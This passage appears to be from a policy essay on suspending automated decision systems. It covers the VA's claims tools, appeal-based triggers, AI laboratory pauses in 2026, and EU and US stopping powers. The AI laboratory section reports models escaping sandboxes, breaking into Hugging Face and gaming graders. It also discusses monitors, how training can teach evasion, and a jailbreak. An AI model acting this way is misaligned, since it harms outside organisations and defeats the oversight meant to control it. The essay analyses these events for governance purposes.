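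A randomised comparison could settle the question. The VA would randomly assign new claims for the same condition to the tool or to staff working without it. Checkers who did not know which method had produced a file would look for missing evidence, whether or not the veteran had appealed. If staff made errors in 6% of claims and the tool in 9%, about 1,200 claims in each group would give the VA an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The tool was making about 50,000 decisions a month by April 2026, so the VA could easily find enough claims.

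The VA's existing records could also provide some evidence of the tool's effect, because the VA introduced it in different offices and for different conditions over several years. Suppose reviewers' send-back rate rose from 24% to 33% in offices that had just received the tool, and from 24% to 30% in similar offices still waiting for it. The tool would then be a plausible cause of three percentage points of the nine-point rise. This evidence would be weaker than a randomised comparison, since the offices that went first may have differed in other ways.

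The VA aims for 96% accuracy in its decisions, which it measures by checking each condition in a sample of claims. Accuracy was close to 94% in April 2026, the highest in two years according to Margarita Devlin, a senior VA official, but that figure covers claims decided both with and without the tool. The VA has not said publicly that missing the target, or reaching any other error rate, would lead it to suspend the tool.

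Suspending the tool would make some veterans wait longer. GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* reports Devlin's testimony that the backlog of claims had fallen below 90,000 by March 2026, 66% lower than in January 2025, though automation may account for only part of that. The VA introduced the tool condition by condition, so it could presumably withdraw it the same way, for example from asthma claims alone. For a slow rise with several possible causes, a sensible first trigger would require the department to run the comparison within a fixed time. A second could then suspend the tool for any condition in which it did clearly worse than staff.

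### A tool whose mistakes nobody appeals

Counting reversals would be almost useless for another VA tool, which handles claims for monthly payments to the families of veterans who died from a service-related injury or illness. The tool can only approve claims, and passes the rest to staff. Few families will challenge a decision to pay them, so even a tool that approved everyone would have a very low reversal rate.

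The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) instead checked random samples of 80 approvals in which high blood pressure had caused or contributed to the death and 80 in which it had not. It estimated that at least 190 of some 8,100 approvals over 12 months had led to improper payments, totaling at least $2.7 million. Nieberg (2026), in *A VA system paid out millions in 'improper' claims*, describes one family that received approval for $22,692 within two days, although the claim needed a medical opinion linking two conditions.

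Nearly all the decisions or letters also had legal or procedural defects, mostly in how they explained the decision. Many listed only the death certificate as evidence. An analyst had reported this problem in April 2020, a month before the VA says it began phasing in the tool, but staff closed the report that same month without changing anything. Later quality checks were unlikely to catch the problem because the checklist for automated decisions focused on whether the software had produced the intended result. Australia's checks on job-seeker penalties had a similar gap.

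The Inspector General recommended strengthening and monitoring the tool and did not call for a suspension, which seems right given the figures. The estimated $2.7 million in improper payments averages about $330 per approval across 8,100 approvals, so suspending the tool would be worthwhile only if delaying a bereaved family's payment did less than about $330 of harm. The estimate is a minimum, but staff would make some errors too. The defective letters don't justify a suspension either, because the VA can rewrite them while payments continue.

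It is less clear that the tool should be making these decisions alone. In a 2022 law, Congress told the department to plan its automation on the principle that automation "should not be end-to-end". The department's plan did not disclose that the tool was approving claims without human involvement, so Congress lacked the information it needed to object. According to the VA Office of Inspector General, the department had revised the checklist to the office's satisfaction by July 2026, but the recommendation to strengthen and monitor the tool remained open.

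### Working out a trigger

When people do appeal, an organisation can calculate how many reversals should stop the rule. In an invented example, reviewers decide 40 appeals a week against one rule, and normally 10% succeed. That averages four reversals a week, but chance alone will produce two in some weeks and seven in others. The organisation pauses the rule in any week with 10 or more reversals.

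If every appeal has the same 10% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of exactly *k* reversals is

C(40, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁴⁰⁻ᵏ.

C(40, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 40 appeals succeed. For *k* = 10 there are about 848 million ways, and the formula gives 0.36%. Adding the chances of 11, 12 and so on up to 40 brings the total to 0.5%, which is the chance of a false alarm in any one week. The chance of a year without one is 0.995⁵², or about 77%, so the chance of at least one false alarm in the year is about 23%. (This is the problem of repeated looks that clinical trials have.)

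Now suppose that a fault raises the true reversal rate to 30%. The same formula, with 0.3 and 0.7 in place of 0.1 and 0.9, gives an 80% chance of a pause in the first week and 96% within two weeks. Other thresholds give these results:

| Pause at | False alarm in one week | At least one false alarm in 52 weeks | Fault detected in the first week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 reversals | 4.2% | 89% | 94% |
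| 9 | 1.5% | 56% | 89% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 23% | 80% |
| 11 | 0.15% | 7% | 69% |
| 12 | 0.04% | 2% | 56% |

A threshold of 10 produces a false alarm about once every four years, which is tolerable if someone can check the rule and restart it within a day or two. An organisation that applied the same trigger to 200 rules would have about one false alarm a week, and would need a higher threshold or enough staff to check them all. The trigger also takes longer to catch smaller faults. If the true rate rises only to 20%, the chance of a pause is 27% a week, so the fault will last nearly four weeks on average before the trigger fires.

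The threshold must change with the number of appeals. In a week with 100 appeals, 10 reversals would be the normal number, so a fixed threshold of 10 would pause the rule more than half the time for no reason. A percentage alone also fails, because one reversal out of two appeals is 50%. Meta's circuit breaker avoids both problems by using the number of successful appeals as well as the ratio. At a 98% success rate, the Colombian cartoon would have reached ten reversals by about the tenth or eleventh of its 215 appeals.

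The independence assumption can also fail. If one lenient reviewer handles all of a week's appeals, reversals will bunch together and false alarms will be more common than the table shows. The organisation should therefore test its threshold on a year or two of past appeals before relying on it.

### What appeals leave out

Many people who receive a wrong decision never appeal. Suppose that a new fault wrongs 50 people a week and that one in 50 of them appeals. That adds one reversal a week to the usual four, which raises the weekly chance of a pause from 0.5% to only about 1.5%. The chance of a pause within a year would be only slightly better than even, and over that year the fault would wrong 2,600 people. The VA's count of evidence-gathering errors has the same weakness, because the department records these errors only when a veteran appeals.

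People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so appealed decisions are not a random sample. The VA's reviewers sent back 35% of the decisions that veterans challenged, while its sample of all claims suggested that about 6% of decisions on individual conditions were wrong. The two figures measure different things, but a gap is to be expected. The reversal rate can also change when the rule has not. If 12 of 40 appeals succeed, and a simpler form then brings in another 80 appeals, of which four succeed, the rate falls from 30% to 13% even though reviewers have found four more wrong decisions.

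Reversals also arrive late. If an appeal takes 12 weeks, this week's reversals reflect the rule as it was 12 weeks ago, and a new fault will operate for at least that long before the trigger can detect it. Sorting reversals by the date of the original decision helps to show when a fault began. The delay also makes the reversal rate a poor guide to when the rule can restart. Appeals against old decisions will keep succeeding for weeks after the rule is repaired, so the organisation needs to test the repaired version on new cases.

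A count of reversals doesn't show why the decisions were reversed. Any reversal based on a fault in the rule itself, as in the first Robodebt ruling, should go straight to someone with the authority to suspend the rule, regardless of how many decisions were reversed that week.

Random audits solve some of these problems. Each week, staff could draw a random sample of the previous week's decisions, including approvals and denials that nobody has challenged, and decide them again without seeing the original result. This covers people who don't appeal and removes most of the delay. An audit of the VA's automated claims system, reported by Fox News, found wrong decisions in 27% of 60 high blood pressure claims, without waiting for those veterans to object. If the 60 claims were a random sample, the true rate was probably between about 16% and 38%, and even the lower figure would justify a closer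 look.

Small samples easily miss rare errors. If 2% of decisions are wrong, a weekly audit of 40 decisions will find no errors in about 45% of weeks. It may also include hardly anyone from a small group whose cases the rule always gets wrong, so auditors should draw extra cases from groups they have reason to worry about, as the Inspector General did with high blood pressure. They also need to check each decision against both the law and the software's instructions.

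## AI laboratories: ending a session, pausing training, withdrawing a model

Nobody appeals against what an AI agent does inside a laboratory's test environment, so the laboratory can't wait for reversals and has to find the errors itself. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both paused parts of their work in 2026 after their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. A laboratory can stop at four levels:

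| Level | What stops | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Action or session | One step or one task | Anthropic blocks an attempt to leave a test environment and ends the task |
| Internal use | Staff access to a model | OpenAI withdraws a long-running model from its own researchers |
| Training | A training run, or some of the tasks in it | OpenAI holds back its largest planned run |
| Public release | Customers' access to a model | Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |

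Stopping an action or session is a case-level hold, and everything further down the table is a process-level suspension. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a strict case-level hold. During tests, software checks whether the model is probing aggressively for a way out of its environment or has unexpectedly reached the internet. If so, the software blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

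*Path to Astra* (2026) describes a milder version that OpenAI built for customers of its Astra model. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or the programming tool Codex, the user may have to review the action before continuing. If another company's software is calling the model directly, the task ends, which makes sense because there may be nobody to ask. OpenAI expects the monitor to interrupt some legitimate work.

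Holds during training may teach a model to evade detection, a side effect that the stops in earlier sections don't have. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. If the laboratory ends every attempt in which it detects an escape, and the model earns nothing, training may teach the model to stay inside its environment, but it may also teach it to escape unnoticed. Anthropic says it modified its training software to avoid encouraging evasion.

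### GPT-4o: doubts that could not block a release

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. The update made the model flatter users and encourage their anger or impulsive plans. Two days later OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions as a quick remedy. The next day it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

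OpenAI published a post-mortem that May. The update had done well in standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had no release test for *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, so it had only the testers' impressions to weigh against the good results, and it released the update. It later promised to block releases on the basis of such judgements even when the measurements looked good.

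Like the Chevron employees who were uneasy about the leaking pipe, the testers could voice a doubt but had no agreed way to call a stop. Giving them one would have done little harm. Before a release, people can keep using the existing version, so a week's delay to investigate a vague complaint only means they wait a week longer for whatever improvement the update brings.

### Restoring a model that ignored restrictions

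In the spring of 2026, a limited group of OpenAI staff were using a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model kept trying when a restriction blocked it, whereas earlier models had given up. In one test, the model was supposed to report its results only on an internal channel, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its *sandbox*, an isolated computer for running a model's commands, and published the results on a public website.

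OpenAI paused internal use of the model. The existing safeguards checked each action separately, but a series of steps that each look acceptable can lead to a result nobody would have approved. Citigroup's controls had the same weakness when they suspended 242 orders from one mistaken basket and let others through. OpenAI built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. The user examines the session and may let the model continue if the alarm was false. The safeguard therefore depends on the person who wants the task finished reading the warning.

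Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. One missed command would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. It timed out before taking effect, so the low rating was partly due to luck. Replaying known failures also provides little evidence about new ones. Limited access under monitoring was still a reasonable next step, since OpenAI could withdraw the model again without affecting any customer.

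### Warnings that did not stop the tests

OpenAI's monitors did not cover everything. They watched many training runs and most of the coding agents its staff used, but not the tests in which it measured how well its models could attack computer systems. In July 2026 agents in one such test, most of them driven by an internal research model, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that some early signals should have triggered a response sooner. Its account and a letter to the company from the Texas congressman Greg Casar (2026) give these dates:

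| Date in 2026 | Warning or event | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | Testing continues |
| 27 June | OpenAI's security systems flag suspicious activity | Testing continues |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an internal service fails | Staff rebuild the service and testing resumes |
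| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face stops the intrusion and discloses it on 16 July |
| 19 July | An alert flags unusual use of credentials | OpenAI starts stopping the tests |

The people who handled the failure on 5 July did not know about the message board. They treated the problem as a fault in one service and restarted the tests once it was fixed, before anyone understood what the agents had been doing with that service. Salesloft made a similar mistake when it asked customers to reconnect Drift before investigators knew how the attacker had got in. Almost eight weeks passed between the first unauthorised internet access and the stop.

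Outsiders can check only part of this. OpenAI did not give Congress the logs. Rep. Greg Casar complains that the independent investigators had six days of supervised access to records covering only 26 June to 13 July, so they could not examine the agents' earlier use of message boards. He also asked how OpenAI had classified the models' risk before the tests and whether the required safeguards were in place. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) makes a similar complaint about Anthropic, which also withheld its logs.

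### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

OpenAI now sets its staff a deadline for dealing with a serious alert. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains the procedure:

1. Software continuously checks the model's internal activity and passes possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. They examine its actions and its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out as it works.
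2. When this monitoring turns up something worrying, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes.
3. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. Those teams have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI also described its plans for automated shutdown in a letter to members of Congress. It sent the letter on 31 August, according to Casar's reply of 2 September. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) gives the date of the reply as the date of the letter.

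The rule settles in advance what happens when nobody is sure. At Knight Capital, the router stayed connected while engineers looked for the fault. At OpenAI, an unexplained alert should end in a pause. Suppose a needless pause costs *C*, a real breach does harm *H*, and the chance that the alert is genuine is *p*. Pausing is the better choice when *pH* exceeds (1 − *p*)*C*, which means

p > C/(H + C).

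If a breach does 100 times as much harm as a needless pause, staff should pause whenever the alert has more than about a 1% chance of being real. Requiring them to rule out a breach conclusively before they continue is therefore less extreme than it sounds.

The delay before the pause is harder to defend. The two half-hours add up to an hour after monitoring detects a problem, and Knight lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, according to Perez, so an hour's delay could allow up to 700 agent-hours of further activity. For a single task, it seems better to pause at once and investigate afterwards, because a false alarm would waste little computing time. Halting a large training run would waste more, which is a reason to let people look first. OpenAI says its eventual goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

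OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, so even an hour's delay would have left plenty of time. But OpenAI refined its monitors using lessons from this incident, and they may do worse on an unfamiliar one. Fortune (2026) points out that the monitors also rely partly on the chain of thought, which does not always reflect a model's actual goals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, answered that the company designs its training to keep models from learning to hide their intentions in the chain of thought.

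The posts also do not say who may end a pause. OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, but it did not name the positions that hold those powers. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

### OpenAI pauses training

After the incident, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided run by run which could resume. It also paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned run for longer.

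A separate stop in August followed a written threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, defines levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the criteria for the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when told only the general aim.

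On 6 August evaluators concluded that they could not rule out this level for Astra, and the next day OpenAI announced that it was pausing any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. The framework required the slowdown, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the definition, but because it had acted while still unsure, the stricter rules had already applied for more than three weeks.

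No published threshold seems to have required the two-week pause. The "Critical" definition measures a model's capabilities, but the problem in July was the models' behavior. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) covers publicly released models and only some risks of models used internally. OpenAI acknowledged that it needed an approach beyond the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. It had said it would first use smaller runs to gather evidence about the models' behaviour, but its posts don't specify what that evidence had to show. It did report one relevant test for Astra, in which researchers gave models the hardest tasks from the July evaluation and watched whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without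 its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI built the test around a failure it already knew about.

On 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental training runs. It planned to release Astra soon, but to let only a group of testers use it for advanced cybersecurity work at first. This restriction keeps the riskiest abilities from most users without delaying the whole model.

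### Anthropic pauses tests and training tasks

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computers in three incidents. An outside company's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own. It also stopped using higher-risk RL *environments* for several weeks. (An environment is a set of tasks with a way of scoring them.)

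A laboratory that pauses tests on a model stops collecting some of the evidence it needs to judge whether the model is dangerous, so it should arguably hold back the model's release until the tests resume. The Oxford vaccine trial, by contrast, kept its follow-up appointments during its pause and continued to collect evidence.

By 31 August both kinds of test were running again. Outside testers must now verify before each evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, and a person must supervise while the model tries to find weaknesses in it. Testers should also check that every task can be solved, since an agent given an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution outside the permitted area. Most RL training had also resumed by then, but some environments were waiting for a manual review and others for better detection software.

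Anthropic had made narrower stops earlier in the year. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview, an earlier model, after noticing that the model was learning to please its graders instead of doing the tasks. It resumed training from a copy saved before the behavior appeared and changed the RL environments that had caused it. In April it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month, much as Google's error-budget policy freezes releases. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and reinstated each one only after it was repaired.

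An experiment supports stopping training in a faulty environment before the model has done any visible harm. Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems to complete its tasks. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. The training was deliberately bad, so the result doesn't show how much damage a few faulty environments would do among many good ones.

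Detection doesn't help if reviewers dismiss the warnings. Anthropic found that staff had sometimes dismissed flagged environments as false alarms and left them in use for too long. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. OpenAI's responders could face similar pressure, since declaring an alert false lets a costly run continue. Anthropic said in a later assessment of the incidents that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added tests that include a misconfigured task with no permitted solution.

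### Fable 5 and Mythos 5: everyone loses access

The US government, not the laboratory, ordered the largest stop of the year. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It was the same model as Mythos 5, which was available only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers, but with additional software that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

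At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive that used export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they were. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available to customers.

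The government was worried about a *jailbreak*, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had found one for Fable 5. The government disclosed no specific finding, so outsiders have to reconstruct most of its case. Only the safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5, and Anthropic itself thought somebody would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of requests. Withdrawing a model after an attack does not undo the attack, so a government that waited for proof of harm would act too late.

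Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objects on several grounds:

- The jailbreak was narrow. The demonstration had found a few minor software flaws that were already known.
- Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find flaws like these without any jailbreak.
- The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak.
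- Nobody had shown Anthropic a jailbreak that led to harm.
- No current model resists every jailbreak, so the same standard would halt nearly all new releases in the industry.

The comparison with other models is Anthropic's best argument. If anyone can get the same help elsewhere, withdrawing Fable 5 removes very little risk. But the comparison covers only the flaws found in the demonstration. The government needed to know whether the same method would release abilities that only Mythos 5 had, and a successful demonstration on easy flaws doesn't settle that either way. That uncertainty could justify a short stop, with a published deadline, while someone tested the method.

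The order's scope fit the legal power behind it better than it fit the danger. An American criminal could use the jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal, and most foreign users had no intention of using it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need ways to check nationality. Such checks would have let American customers keep their access but would not have fixed the jailbreak.

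On 26 June the government allowed selected organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It ended the directive on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*), and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal. Perez notes that by then Anthropic had trained software to block the jailbreak used in the demonstration, and values this restart because the government tied it to evidence. However, blocking one jailbreak does not show that there are no others, so if the government was originally worried about unknown jailbreaks, the fix addressed only part of its concern.

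Senators argued in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, that the government could not be passive about such models, but they criticised the lack of transparency in how it had acted. Anthropic also accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a statute set out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would create one such power. In the same weeks, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 under protest at the government's request. Its agreements with the government were all voluntary, so it could in principle have refused.

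### Promises to stop

Of these stops, only the August pause of work on Astra clearly followed a threshold published beforehand, although laboratories had once promised more. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes three early company policies that all set conditions for halting development or release if safeguards proved insufficient.

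In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor reported that the aim was to avoid slowing development. The argument for the exception is that a careful laboratory that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. OpenAI had already adopted a similar exception for releases. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had released a comparable one.

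These exceptions apply just when the promise would matter. If two laboratories are level, neither has a significant lead, so neither has to stop, even if both would rather they both stopped. To address this, Anthropic called in its August post for a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down together. Its own pauses that summer show that a laboratory can stop without having promised to, but they were limited to tests and some training tasks, and Anthropic chose when they ended.

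In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that a developer should need a *safety case* before continuing training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to training as well as release. OpenAI argues that confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of progress, and that safety lets progress go further.

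A safety case makes training wait until someone has given good reasons to think it safe, whereas a trigger lets training continue until someone finds evidence of danger. At OpenAI, that evidence went unrecognised for weeks. Requiring a safety case makes it less likely that training will continue by default because someone overlooked a warning. The developer could still write a persuasive argument that omits the warning, particularly if its own managers judge the argument. When a drug trial is under a clinical hold, the FDA decides whether the sponsor's answer is good enough. A safety case for training would need a similarly independent reviewer with access to the laboratory's logs.

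## European law, American rules and proposals for new stopping powers

AI companies themselves decided on nearly all the stops at their laboratories in 2026, and the US government had to use an export-control order to get Fable 5 withdrawn. European law provides more stopping powers. Some provisions protect one person from one decision and others allow a whole system to be shut down, but only the recent law on platform work clearly connects the two.

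### Holding one decision in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, such as refusing a loan. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, a law permits it or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can give their side, contest the decision and have a human step in. The article does not suspend the decision in the meantime, so an account that a company has closed may stay closed until a human steps in.

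Under Article 18 of the GDPR, someone who disputes the accuracy of their personal data can require the organisation to stop using the data while it checks, although this does not stop the decision itself. The organisation may still store the data, and may use it for a few purposes such as legal claims or an important public interest. It must tell the person before it lifts the restriction.

How much this helps depends on timing. Suppose a travel database wrongly shows that a woman has emigrated, and a benefits agency is about to cut her payments. If she disputes the record before the cut, the agency may not be able to rely on it, and her payments would continue. Freezing the record after the cut does not restore them.

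Article 22 also applies only to decisions "based solely" on automated processing. A European agency that cancelled payments as Australia did, with an official who was involved but never decided whether to cancel, could argue that Article 22 did not apply. The EU's Court of Justice weakened this kind of argument in 2023 by ruling that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

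### Platform work: from one complaint to the whole system

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. They can have a human review significant decisions and contest decisions that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*. The platform has two weeks to answer a request for review. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation.

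The directive goes further than the GDPR by also requiring the platform to take the steps needed to avoid such decisions in future, including, where appropriate, changing the automated system or ceasing to use it. The platform has the same duty if its own evaluation, required at least every two years, finds a high risk of discrimination or finds that decisions infringed workers' rights.

Robodebt lacked this connection, which is why the tribunal's rulings did not stop the averaging. Under the directive, a single upheld complaint obliges the platform to deal with the cause. The duty is weaker than a proper trigger for suspension, because the platform decides what action is appropriate and may keep using the rule while it decides. If a faulty location check had locked out 200 couriers and one complained, the platform could reinstate her, retrain its support staff and consider that sufficient.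 The other 199 would then need a court or an inspector to find that response inadequate.

Most of them would not yet have even that. A directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to pass by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to an EUobserver survey cited in the Hungarian news site 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive. In late November, eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026).

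Until a country passes a law implementing the directive, a courier there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. The European Commission can take late governments to court, and the court can impose fines and daily penalties. In 2025 Germany had to pay €34 million for its delay in implementing a directive on whistleblowers. These penalties put pressure on governments but don't help a courier whose account an app has just closed.

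### Italy bans ChatGPT for four weeks

Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR lets a national data protection authority limit or ban an organisation's processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently. An AI service has to process its users' data to serve them, so a ban in effect suspends the whole system rather than a single decision.

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, a fault in ChatGPT had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and some subscribers' payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it and did not check users' ages, and that ChatGPT produced false statements about people. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in response.

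On 11 April the Garante set out what OpenAI had to do by the end of the month to have the ban lifted:

- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data;
- base its training on consent or legitimate interest, and no longer on its contract with users;
- let people object to the use of their data, including people who had never used ChatGPT;
- let people have false information about them corrected or, if that was technically impossible, deleted;
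- ask users in Italy to confirm their age.

A full system for checking ages could wait until 30 September. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April.

Few of the stops in earlier sections had restart conditions as clear as these. The hardest condition had a later deadline, so it did not prolong the ban. But the conditions mostly concerned notices and procedures, and OpenAI did not have to show that ChatGPT made fewer false statements about people than before. The data leak, the most urgent reason for acting, had been fixed before the ban began.

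Limiting the ban to Italy was easier than excluding foreigners from Fable 5, because an internet address roughly indicates a user's location but not their nationality. The greater limitation is that the power depends on personal data, so a data protection authority would struggle to use it against a model that finds flaws in software, however dangerous the model was.

### The AI Act's stopping powers

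The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals with AI systems directly. Its strictest rules concern *high-risk* systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit. It distinguishes the *provider*, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, from the *deployer*, which uses it. The main stopping provisions are:

| Article | Who acts | On what grounds | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
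| 14(4)(e) | The deployer's human overseer | None specified | The running system |
| 26(5) | The deployer | Reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk | The deployer's own use |
| 20 | The provider | Reason to think that the system breaks the Act | The system, which the provider may have to withdraw, disable or recall |
| 79 | A national authority | The system presents a risk and breaks the Act | Sale of the system, or its use if the authority orders a recall |
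| 82 | A national authority | The system obeys the Act but still presents a risk | Whatever the authority considers necessary to remove the risk |
| 83 | A national authority | Continuing formal faults, such as missing documentation | Sale of the system, or its use if the authority orders a recall |
| 93 | The European Commission | The Commission considers it necessary | A general-purpose model, which the provider must restrict, withdraw or recall |

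None of these puts a single case on hold, except that an overseer may also intervene in a system's operation without stopping it. A person affected by a high-risk system can ask for an explanation of its role in the decision or complain to a national authority. But Perez points out in his survey of the law that the authority need only take the complaint into account.

Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, a system's provider or deployer normally has at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company doesn't act, the national authority must restrict or ban the system. Other member states must also restrict it if the Commission finds the measure justified. A company that ignores a Commission request under Article 93 risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

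When people speak of the Act's stop button, they usually mean Article 14(4)(e). The provider must build a high-risk system so that a human overseer can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The provider must describe the oversight measures in its technical documentation and the instructions for use. Perez observes that the Act doesn't define a safe state, and that no public authority may press the button or order anyone else to press it.

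A safe state is harder to define for an AI agent than for a machine with moving parts. Suppose someone stops an agent after it has paid 150 of 400 customer refunds. Another 20 payments may still be waiting in the bank's queue. Without a reliable list of who has been paid, staff who finish the job by hand will pay some customers twice and others not at all. A safe state for this agent would have to include that list and a decision about the queued payments.

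The deployer's duty to suspend use under Article 26(5) has a weak trigger. It applies when the deployer has reason to think that following the instructions may create a risk, but the provider writes the instructions and the deployer usually can't inspect the model. After a serious incident, the deployer must inform the provider first and then the authority. Deadlines for reporting serious incidents to an authority range from two to 15 days. None of these provisions requires anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

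The Act can also place the duty on one company while another has the means of carrying it out. If a bank puts its own name on a high-risk system, it becomes the provider in place of the company that built the model, even though that company may still run the model on its own servers. The company must help the bank comply with the Act, but the Act ties that help mainly to certification and doesn't mention stopping.

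Most of these rules have little practical effect so far. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, including those to build a stop button, suspend use and withdraw a faulty system. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive areas such as employment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. Authorities have had the powers in Articles 82 and 83 since 2 August 2026, but they have few high-risk duties to enforce with them yet.

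### American agencies must switch off what they cannot vouch for

The nearest American equivalent binds only the federal government. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, covers *high-impact* AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The VA's tools for veterans' claims would presumably count. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. An agency must stop any high-impact use that does not follow these practices.

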